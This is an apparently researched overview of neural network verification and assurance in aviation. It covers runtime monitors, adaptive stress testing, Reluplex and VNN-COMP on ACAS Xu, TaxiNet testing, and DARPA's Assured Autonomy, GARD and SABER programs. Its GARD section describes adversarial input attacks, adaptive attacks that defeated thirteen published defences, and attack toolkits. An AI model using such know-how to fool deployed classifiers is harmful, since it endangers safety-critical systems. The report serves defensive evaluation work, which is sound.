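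The monitor also has to finish its calculation in time. Johnson (2024), in *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, describes a monitor that repeatedly calculates everywhere an underwater vehicle could go next, including after a thruster fails. It uses only the network's effect on the vehicle, not the network's internals. Spacecraft have slower processors, and a 2025 study by Hobbs and others, cited in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), examined how long learned controllers and their runtime assurance take to compute for spacecraft.

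### Searching for the likeliest failure

If one in a million simulated encounters ends in a collision, engineers who pick encounters at random will need about a million runs to see a collision. Adaptive stress testing, which NASA offers as a software package called AdaStress, instead uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward.

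The program chooses what goes wrong at each step of a simulation, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. Its reward for each choice is the logarithm of that event's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the run with the highest total reward is the most likely path to a failure.

For example, the drone might hit the mast after three independent gusts, each with a probability of 1 in 10, or after a single sensor fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Using base-10 logarithms, the rewards are −3 and −4, so the program should select the gusts. Knowing the more likely failure helps engineers decide what to fix first.

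*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a test of the method on a prototype of ACAS X, the planned replacement for the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. A failure occurred when two aircraft passed within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulator contained models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, and was too complicated to control directly, so the testing program chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators instead.

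The search found several categories of near-collision, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X team. Comparing ACAS X with the existing system also made them more confident that the new one would be safer. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) says that the results contributed to the certification case and so to RTCA's acceptance of ACAS X. This is strong evidence that the method is useful, since the results informed a real decision about a safety system, but it is weaker evidence for NASA's software, because the researchers used a separate package.

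The method doesn't estimate how often a system fails. Thousands of unlikely paths to failure could add up to a greater risk than the most likely one, and all the probabilities come from whoever built the simulator.

### Getting rules out of a network

SafeDNN analyzes the neural network directly. Brat describes it as a formal analysis that infers properties engineers can use to understand, verify, debug or test the network. His diagram shows the analysis working backwards from a desired output to the inputs that are guaranteed to produce it.

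A toy network shows how this can work. It takes the distance d to another aircraft, in metres, and the closing speed v, in metres per second. It has two internal neurons:

a = max(0, 20v − d)

b = max(0, d − 500)

The network commands a turn when a − b is greater than zero. If a is active (above zero) and b is not, then a − b equals a, so the network must command a turn. Neuron a is active when d is less than 20v, and b is inactive when d is at most 500. The inferred rule is that the network commands a turn when the other aircraft is within 500 m and less than 20 seconds away. This holds for every such input, including untested ones.

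An engineer could compare the rule with the requirement from FRET and suspect a problem with slow approaches. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the value of a stays at zero until the distance drops below 100 m. The network therefore starts its turn about 30 seconds after the aircraft crosses the 250 m line, but the requirement allows only two seconds.

Two neurons have four possible combinations of active and inactive, and 49 neurons have more than 500 trillion. Many of those never occur, but Johnson shows a network with seven layers of seven neurons whose possible outputs still form 1,250 separate pieces. Networks that process images are far larger. Brat names Boeing and VMware as industrial contacts for SafeDNN but gives no figures for its results on their networks.

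### Safety cases that change

AdvoCATE helps engineers write assurance cases, starting from an analysis of what could go wrong. Brat gives the example of a drone that meets a light aircraft. He grades the risk of a near-collision as 2B, where the number stands for severity and the letter for likelihood. Adding a detect-and-avoid system and a way to terminate the flight lowers the rating to 2D.

D depends on assumptions, such as how often the drone meets other aircraft. A dynamic case connects these assumptions to flight data. If the engineers had assumed one encounter in 1,000 flights and the data showed ten, the argument for D would no longer hold, and the operator would have to add another safeguard or stop flying. Brat reports that Ames has extended AdvoCATE to support such cases, but gives no results from using one in operation.

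*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes using AdvoCATE at the design stage for a rover that drives around a grid looking for unusually hot spots. A hazard analysis in AdvoCATE led to 28 requirements, including one that the battery must never run out. The researchers formalised them all in FRET and verified them against models of the rover. Seven needed a workaround because FRET has no way to write "for every" or "there exists".

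### Do companies use the tools?

For FRET alone, Brat's slides list Lockheed, GE, Bosch, Galois, the RTX technology center and Collins in Ireland. The slides do not separate companies that rely on a tool from those that once tried it, and outside evidence suggests that the difference matters.

Collins Aerospace gave university researchers 14 requirements and 20 test cases for an example aircraft engine controller, and the researchers turned them into 42 FRET requirements. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) adds that the two sides met monthly for ten months and that Collins staff reviewed the formal versions. However, the university team did the formalising, and the controller was a research example.

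Lockheed supplied the test problems for the monitoring experiments. Galois is better described as a developer of the monitoring software than as a customer. Scott (2024) presents the software on the company's behalf in *Copilot*, and his example of a user is NASA, which has used it to monitor drone test flights.

Brat's most specific claim is that GE integrated AdaStress into its own testing tools. That would be adoption outside NASA, but the claim comes from NASA and includes no date, product or result.

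Part of the difficulty is how much work the tools require. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) calls FRET, together with a NASA tool for checking control diagrams, the most advanced toolchain of its kind in aerospace. But it also points out that engineers have to rewrite each requirement in FRETISH, match variables by hand and learn several specialised programs.

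FRET is better established among academics, who were still publishing new case studies in 2026. Regulators have also shown interest. *AI Verification Tools* (Agogino, 2025) summarised the Ames group's research for an FAA meeting on AI in August 2025. On this evidence, most of the industrial links appear to be collaborations or trials.

### What the camera misses

The drone's requirement depends on a measured distance. If the drone relies on a camera and its neural network fails to recognise an approaching aircraft, the recorded distance never falls below 250 m, so the formula stays true and the monitor gives no warning. Runtime assurance fails in the same way, because no switching rule can account for a mast that the drone hasn't detected.

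One remedy is to write a requirement for the camera. Chakraborty and colleagues required the dressing robot to detect potential collisions with a high level of accuracy, which they formalised as a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot detects a collision risk whenever one exists. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes the work, supported by NASA and a British research agency, that lets FRET express such probabilities. FRET's check for impossible requirements still does not cover probabilistic requirements.

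The phrase "whenever one exists" is a larger problem. A person can label each situation in a laboratory and count the robot's mistakes, but in operation the robot can detect a risk only through its own sensors, which the requirement is meant to check. A full specification would need the pixel-by-pixel definition of an aircraft that nobody can write. Johnson lists the difficulty of specifying perception among the open challenges for learned components.

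SafeDNN's rules don't solve this problem, because an engineer can easily read a rule about distance and speed but can't make sense of one about a million pixels. Brat mentions another approach, replacing the network with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes one thing for another, and then analysing the rest of the system formally.

An aircraft that is hard to see against a cloud in one image will probably be hard to see in the next, so the network's misses are likely to be related, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose tests show that the network misses an aircraft in 10% of images. The chance of it missing the same aircraft in three images in a row could be close to one in ten, compared with one in 1,000 if the misses were independent.

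## How did an aircraft collision-avoidance system become the standard test for neural network verifiers?

To prove something about a neural network, researchers needed one whose inputs they could describe. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, has 45 such networks. They take distances, angles and speeds instead of pixels, so engineers can write down the right answer for many situations. The networks were also small enough for a proof to be feasible, though too hard for the general-purpose solvers of the time.

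### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the drone version of ACAS X, the system on which researchers tried adaptive stress testing. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or weak right (a turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (a turn at 3).

The system's designers worked out its choices in advance and stored them as a table of scores, one for each advisory in each situation. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

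*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it to 120 million situations with five scores each, but it still took up more than 2 gigabytes, and it had to be under about 120 megabytes to fit on the computers in existing aircraft. Newer computers could hold the table, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

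Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes and disagreed with the table about the best advisory in 2% of situations. But computing its answer took 50 times as long as looking one up. This was too slow, because the system has one second between advisories and may have to consider 30 other aircraft.

They solved the problem by training a separate network for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. With five advisories and nine times, that made 45 networks, each with the remaining five quantities as inputs. Each network was about a fiftieth the size of the original, and the system runs only the one that fits the situation, so it became slightly faster than the table.

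In simulation, the first 45 networks were less safe than the table, with 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters compared with the table's 1.47. Two changes to the training reduced the networks' rate to 1.45, although they still reversed the direction of a turn more often than the table did. Julian and colleagues think a network can do better than the table it learned from because its output varies smoothly between the table's entries, while the table uses the nearest entry.

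This smoothness also makes the networks hard to check. Engineers could in principle check every entry in a table, but a network also gives an answer for every point between those entries, and 10 million simulated encounters can't cover them all.

The networks do not seem to have replaced the lookup tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still says the system runs on tables, which take up several gigabytes for horizontal manoeuvres alone, and proposes another way to shrink them. So the most studied networks in verification are probably prototypes that no aircraft relies on.

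### Exact answers and quick bounds

A verification question consists of a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier searches the range for an input that breaks the condition. If it finds one, anyone can run the network on that input and confirm the violation. If it shows that no such input exists, the condition holds for every input in the range.

The ACAS Xu networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, the same kind of neuron as in the toy network for SafeDNN. Each unit is either on or off, and it outputs zero when it is off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods handle quickly. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed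 to be fast on every network.

A network with two units shows what verifiers can do about this. Its input x lies between −1 and 2, and it computes

p = max(0, x)

q = max(0, x − 1)

y = p − q

Suppose y is the score of an advisory and has to stay below 1.5. Checking every combination gives an exact answer:

- If both units are off, x is at most 0 and y is 0.
- If only p is on, x is between 0 and 1, and y equals x, so it is at most 1.
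- If both are on, y = x − (x − 1), which is 1.
- Only q being on would require x to be below 0 and above 1, which is impossible.

So y never exceeds 1, and the property holds.

Interval bounds are much faster to compute because they need only one pass through the network, however many units it has. Since x is between −1 and 2, p is between 0 and 2 and q is between 0 and 1. Subtracting the smallest q from the largest p shows that y is at most 2, which is too loose to prove that y stays within the limit of 1.5. The bound is loose because p reaches 2 only when x is 2, where q is 1, not 0. Interval arithmetic ignores that p and q depend on the same x, and in a deep network this kind of error can grow with every layer.

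Linear bounds keep x in the calculation. Over this range, p never rises above the line ⅔(x + 1), and q never falls below the line s(x − 1), for any slope s between 0 and 1. Therefore

y ≤ ⅔(x + 1) − s(x − 1).

With s = 0 or s = 1, the right-hand side can reach 2, which is no better than the interval bound. Setting s = ⅔ cancels the x terms and leaves y ≤ 4/3, which proves the property without considering any combinations.

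The new bound is still above the true maximum of 1. If the limit had been 1.2, the verifier would have had to split the problem at x = 0. When x is below zero, both units are off, so y is 0. When x is above zero, p is exactly x, and choosing s = 1 gives y ≤ 1. The verifier would therefore need to check only two cases instead of all four on/off combinations, and on a large network a good verifier can skip far more than half of the combinations.

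### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built at Stanford, is named after ReLU and simplex, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables, allows their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily, and corrects the violations one at a time.

In the two-unit network, Reluplex would look for an x that makes y at least 1.5. It might start by setting p's output to 1.5 and then move x to 1.5 so that p's input matches. Now q's input is 0.5, but its output is still 0. Raising that output to 0.5 lowers y to 1. Raising x to its limit of 2 doesn't help, because p and q rise together.

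After five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits on it. If q is off, x is at most 1, and so is y. If q is on, x is at least 1, which means p must be on too, and y is 1. Reluplex never has to split on p. Katz and colleagues often found the same in the larger ACAS Xu networks, where splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the others.

Reluplex was first compared with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours per question. It answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. The best of the other solvers answered three.

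Then they tested ten properties of the networks, in which the advisory with the lowest score is the best. These are seven of them:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
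| 3. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| 4. The same, in a different set of situations | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| 5. If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | none |
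| 8. With a large vertical separation, after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep recommending a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The decision could well be right, but it means the property was a poor specification, which the engineers learned only after the networks had failed it.

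The violation of property 8 was a real fault, since the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to copy. But simulations had already found the discrepancy, and Reluplex confirmed it with a specific input. The properties Reluplex proved are therefore stronger evidence of its value than this violation.

Reluplex computed its proofs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected for it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

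Julian and Kochenderfer, two of the five people behind Reluplex, had also helped build the ACAS Xu networks. This probably explains much of how the system became a benchmark, since people who needed a proof were working with people who could write a verifier. The Reluplex team also put its experiments online so others could try the same verification problems.

### From days to two minutes

Katz and others followed Reluplex with Marabou, a more general verifier. Researchers are still extending the original idea, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies it to the convolutional networks used for images. But the fastest tools now combine linear bounds with splitting.

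The most successful verifier is α,β-CROWN, from a group of universities led by a team at the University of Illinois. The α refers to a method for tuning slopes, such as s in the two-unit example, and the β to a way of including the splits in the bounds. Both run well on graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once.

Researchers have compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,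 2026) reports eleven teams with 13 tools.

ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks. It has 186 questions, because the first four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each. In 2026 the tools had 116 seconds for each question, and three of them answered all 186, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding violations in 47. When these questions were new, some took days and some never finished. Graphics processors probably account for part of the improvement, but better algorithms must account for much of it.

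ACAS Xu therefore no longer distinguishes between the best tools, but it is still useful for checking a new one. SuperSimple, which its author deliberately kept basic, solved only half of the problems.

α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 points. Vibecheck came a close second with 2,279, and its story may matter more for the future of the field. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It mostly combines techniques that other groups had published, which suggests that a small team can now catch up with years of specialised programming fairly cheaply.

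PyRAT came third with 1,814 points. Its main developer is the CEA, the French public research organisation for nuclear and alternative energy, so here a government laboratory built a leading verifier itself. PyRAT represents sets of values with zonotopes, shapes that record which quantities vary together. In the two-unit network, a zonotope would keep some of the connection between p and q that intervals discard. On an ordinary processor, PyRAT also accounts for rounding errors, which Reluplex could not fully do.

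PyRAT's source code is closed, but academics can get a free licence. The CEA also develops CAISAR, an open-source platform that lets engineers write a specification once and pass it to several verifiers.

PyRAT did much worse than the two leaders on some problems. One benchmark contains 68 true statements about the stability of a neural network that controls a simulated drone. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68, and PyRAT proved none.

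All these verifiers can have bugs, which are dangerous because they can produce false proofs. Some benchmarks test for this directly. The α,β-CROWN team designed one with violations that are deliberately hard to find, and their own tool lost first place on it because of a single incorrect answer. Another tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers across the main track that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Users currently have to trust the verifiers themselves, but Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

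### How large a network can they handle?

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The benchmark that uses it dates from 2022, and its hardest questions allow all 150,528 input values to change at once.

The best example of networks that the tools have handled is a set of components for databases and video streaming, with up to 37 million parameters. α,β-CROWN answered all 194 questions about them. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also answered 20 of 21 questions about image generators with up to 68 million parameters.

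These figures overstate how well verification scales. The image generators have only five inputs, and the database and video networks have at most 308. The tools have trouble with much smaller networks when the input is a whole picture. On classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, which sort tiny photographs into 100 categories, the best tool answered 80% of the questions.

Transformers, the type of network behind most modern AI, are even harder to verify. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of two image transformers and had to make them shallow and narrow, with about 70,000 parameters each. They also replaced one standard component with another. The networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. Large language models have billions of parameters, far outside this range.

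Engineers can train a network so that it is easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One such network in the 2026 benchmarks classified 84% of small test images correctly. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stayed correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 parts in 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 parts in 255, the figures were 57% and 35%. These were among the best networks of their kind. The competition included 60 questions about them, many chosen for their difficulty, and the winning tool answered 38.

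The properties are also modest. Most of the image benchmarks test whether a small change to a picture can alter the network's answer, not whether the answer is right. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the tools resolved 99 of 100 queries about slight camera movements, but those movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, while a drone's operator would want to know about movements of metres.

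### Putting the network in the aircraft

Engineers can prove that an ACAS Xu network always advises a strong right turn in some situation without knowing whether the turn prevents a collision. That depends on factors such as how the aircraft moves and what the network advises a second later. Researchers call this the closed-loop problem, and DARPA's Assured Autonomy program supported early work on it.

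The yearly ARCH workshop runs a friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, for tools that verify neural networks together with the systems they control. The 2026 edition had four tools and 12 benchmarks, and the organisers did not rank the tools. One of the four, CROWN-Reach, extends α,β-CROWN.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks with 100 units each. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above another one and is descending towards its altitude. The specification requires the first aircraft to stay more than 100 feet above or below the other for the next ten seconds.

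CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, checked four rates of descent under each of two assumptions about how hard the pilot reacts. It proved the aircraft safe in three of the eight cases and found violations in the other five, taking less than a quarter of a second each time.

The system failed in five of eight cases, but no advisory could have prevented four of those failures, so they reveal little about the networks. In the fastest descent, the aircraft starts at most 133 feet above the other one and descends at 28.5 feet per second. Even if the pilot immediately pulls up as hard as the benchmark allows, at a third of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft will be only 97 feet above the other after two seconds. At 25.5 feet per second, the best possible response from 129 feet falls short of the required separation by about six inches. A violation also isn't a near-collision,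 because the two aircraft are at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally throughout the test.

Loose bounds are a bigger problem in a closed loop, because uncertainty about the aircraft's position at one step becomes the range of inputs for the next. In a spacecraft-docking benchmark whose controller had only 512 internal units, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its estimate of the possible positions grew so much over 40 seconds that CORA could prove nothing.

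Training can also make a controller faster to verify. CORA verified two controllers for a robot that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It took 412 seconds to verify the one with standard training and about two seconds to verify the one trained to tolerate uncertainty.

### Who supplied what?

Government bodies supplied the problem. The FAA sponsored the work on compressing the table, under an Air Force contract. One of the three authors worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the FFRDC that had published much of the earlier research on ACAS X. NASA's drone Ikhana carried ACAS Xu on test flights in 2014. Without these organisations, researchers would surely have found other small networks to verify, but probably not ones with such a clear safety purpose and such meaningful inputs.

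Public laboratories have continued to supply problems. Three researchers from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government-sponsored laboratory, helped propose a VNN-COMP benchmark about electricity grids. Verifiers must check whether a network's plan for a grid can break physical limits such as the capacity of a power line. Companies also supply problems. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out, and seven verifiers solved every test case involving them.

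Companies and government agencies both funded this work. Katz and colleagues acknowledge a grant from Intel for part of the work on Reluplex. They also thank Neal Suchy of the FAA for comments and support, as do Julian and colleagues. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing at VNN-COMP 2026. The US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the German Research Foundation supported the organisers' research. Six of the nine organisers also work on tools that competed, so some of this public money presumably paid for verifiers, but the acknowledgements do not match grants to tools.

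The methods came mainly from universities. Stanford researchers created Reluplex, and university groups developed α,β-CROWN and most of its rivals. The clear exception is the CEA, whose own staff built PyRAT. The US government's most distinctive contribution was a real system worth verifying, along with officials and laboratory staff willing to let outsiders work on it.

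## What did DARPA's programs produce?

DARPA's programs produced open-source tools, shared test problems and demonstrations on real vehicles, but not enough evidence to certify a complex neural network for safety-critical flight. Most of this work came from Assured Autonomy, which dealt with vehicles that contain learned components, and GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), which dealt with inputs deliberately altered to fool a model. A newer program, SABER, tests the security of the military's existing AI systems.

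### How a program works

A DARPA program manager chooses a problem, sets targets and picks outside teams to work on it. Managers usually stay for only a few years, and many come from universities or companies. Bruce Draper, who took over the GARD program, is a computer science professor at Colorado State University, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*. DARPA, whose 2026 budget is $4.3 billion across all fields, funds research up to a proof of concept and expects other organisations, which it calls transition partners, to put the results into use.

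DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), is a good example of the model. It set out a 48-month program in three phases. Several teams would develop theory and defences, and one team would build the test bed. A separate government evaluator would design the test scenarios and run the evaluations, with reviews about every six months. DARPA could fund a team one phase at a time, so it could easily drop teams that did badly.

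The call also barred any organisation that developed theory or defences from building the test bed, so that no team would evaluate its own work. Assured Autonomy separated these roles less strictly. Its evaluation team for aircraft came from Boeing, which had also built the network under test.

### Assured Autonomy on land, at sea and on the runway

Existing safety standards assume that a system stops learning once it enters service. DARPA launched Assured Autonomy in 2017 to provide "continual assurance" for systems that keep learning. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines this as assurance that engineers provide provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate in operation as the system and its surroundings change. The research therefore covered both design-time tools, which would use proof and simulation to establish the conditions in which a learned component behaves well,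 and operational tools, which would detect when the system had left those conditions.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the demonstrations on three kinds of vehicle that ended the 18-month first phase. On land, HRL Laboratories worked with an Army vehicle center on a small military truck that had to follow a planned path around obstacles. Its learned component classified laser readings as ground or not ground, and HRL proved some correctness properties of the method. At sea, Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected equipment on the seafloor. Johnson explains that one of Vanderbilt's problems was to verify that small changes in a sonar image would not make a network mislabel a pipe or an obstacle.

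DARPA reported "significant" improvements on both vehicles but gave no figures. The aircraft problem is much better documented.

Boeing's network, TaxiNet, helps an aircraft taxi along a runway. It takes pictures from a camera on the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A hand-written controller then steers. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the whole arrangement in a flight simulator. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, or

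□(CTE ≤ 1.5),

where CTE is the distance from the centreline and □ means "at all times from now on". Many of the tests started the aircraft up to 8 m off the line, so for these the researchers used a weaker version:

◇[0,10] □(CTE ≤ 1.5).

This means the aircraft must get within 1.5 m of the line in the first 10 seconds and then stay that close until the 30-second run ends.

The simulator provides the aircraft's true position, so nobody has to define a centreline in pixels. The 1.5 m limit is still a judgment, and *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) uses 2 m for an aircraft doing the same task.

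Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data, but random testing was enough to expose failures. In more than 4,000 random runs, with varied weather, times of day and starting positions, the aircraft met the requirement only 55% of the time and left the runway in 9% of runs.

The researchers then looked for causes. Performance was poor in the early morning, when the light was dim, and about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crossed it and hid the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons. Since the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture at those times, they switched off shadows in the simulator, and the erratic behaviour disappeared. When they reran the failures using the true position instead of the network's estimates, the controller succeeded every time,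 so the network's errors had caused all of them.

Retraining helped a great deal:

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same, with conditions spread more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the difficult stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

The training sets stayed the same size, so the gain came from choosing better images. But the last version did worse than the other retrained versions on the easier parts of the runway. In another experiment, adding images of the intersection to an existing training set lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%.

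Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, and point out that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy. Their method is a convincing way to find and explain faults, but it provides much weaker assurance than the proofs DARPA hoped for, because it relies entirely on simulated runs and establishes nothing about conditions the researchers did not try.

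### Watching the network

Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota on the other half of the aircraft problem. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's position without using the network. The preferred monitor adds up GPS velocity readings. Another finds the centreline with conventional image processing, and its estimate also corrects the errors that build up in the GPS estimate. If neither is available, an inertial monitor uses measured acceleration.

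A selector picks the most trustworthy estimate, and a contingency manager then orders the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. Collins generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

To test the monitors, Collins trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. In the runs that Cofer shows, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but he gives no success rate. DARPA also reported a test in which a small real aircraft steered around an obstacle and stopped when someone obscured its camera.

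Cofer himself raises the main difficulty, which is whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. They can on a runway, where the aircraft can use GPS and follow a painted line. But monitors this good could probably have steered the aircraft, so the demonstration is little evidence that the approach would work for tasks that only a network can do.

The second phase moved on to collision avoidance in flight. A Boeing network proposed a manoeuvre, and Collins's software predicted whether it would keep the aircraft well clear of another. If not, the software chose a conventional planner's route. This time engineers could also analyse the network directly, because its inputs were a few numbers. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, confirmed that the network always turned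 away, as expected, when both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart. Marabou also found a case in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

By then Cofer thought that simple networks with a few well-defined inputs might meet even the strictest aviation standards, but that complex ones, such as those for vision, could not yet. TaxiNet is a vision network, so the problem the program started with was still unsolved when the program ended. DARPA has since funded a follow-on, ANSR, which combines learning with explicit symbolic reasoning.

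### GARD and the defences that failed

Small changes to an input can make a neural network give a wrong answer, even when a person would barely notice them. When DARPA (2019) announced GARD, researchers had already proposed dozens of attacks and defences, but most defences worked only against particular attacks. DARPA wanted defences that would work against broad classes of attack, and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

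The call divided the work into theory, defences and evaluation. Theory teams had to publish papers, for example on how to measure vulnerability or which systems can be defended. Defence teams had to protect models that process still images and either sound or video, and they had numerical targets.

These targets used four measurements of a model's accuracy. N is its accuracy when nobody attacks it, and P its accuracy under attack with no defence. B and M are its accuracy under attack with an existing defence and with the new one. The scores were

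recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement = (M − P) / (B − P).

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack. An existing defence raises accuracy under attack to 30%, and a new one raises it to 50%. The new defence recovers 40 of the 80 percentage points lost to the attack, which is half of the loss and twice the 20 points that the existing defence recovers.

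| Both scores had to exceed | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |

The new defence would pass the first phase and fail the second. The final targets for sound and video look like a design mistake. Even a defence that recovered all the lost accuracy could score above 100 for improvement only if the existing defence recovered less than 1% of it. In the example, that means the existing defence raised accuracy from 10% to less than 10.8%. A team could therefore miss the target because someone else had already published a mediocre defence.

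Both scores also depend on how good the attack is. A defence can look strong because the testers used an attack that was not designed to beat it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers read the papers on thirteen published defences, looked for possible weaknesses and built an attack for each. They got around all thirteen, although the developers had tested their own defences. The researchers had not picked the thirteen for being easy to break, and they allowed that some of the underlying techniques might still be useful.

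That result appeared about two months after GARD's planned start, so it describes the problem the program faced, not the quality of the defences it funded. It does raise a doubt about GARD's rules, which relied only on published attacks and treated inventing new ones as out of scope. The test-bed team could adapt published attacks to a scenario and had to add new ones as they were published. But unless someone also tailored attacks to each defence, GARD's scores would tend to be too high.

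### Armory and the toolbox

The evaluation strand seems to have left the most behind. DARPA's *GARD* lists four public resources:

- Armory, a test bed for running repeatable evaluations of defences.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library from IBM that developers can use to attack, defend and evaluate their own models.
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying attacks that use printed patches in real scenes.
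- A self-study collection from Google Research, with "test dummies" that each represent a common approach to building defences.

A shared test bed saves a lot of work. If every defence runs in the same software, researchers can test one without first rebuilding it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that in one earlier review of published defences, the researchers spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than testing their security. In comments to MeriTalk, Draper made a similar case for openness, comparing the field with cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them.

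DARPA's list does not include scores, so it does not show whether any defence recovered 95% of lost accuracy, or even 70%. This makes it hard to judge the part of the program that the call described as central. On the public record, GARD did more to show people how to test defences than to produce defences that work.

### SABER and systems in the field

GARD's call excluded attacks on military systems. Several years later, DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) noted that most demonstrations of attacks on AI had still taken place under laboratory conditions, where researchers control the data and the access. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to address this by setting up a model red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

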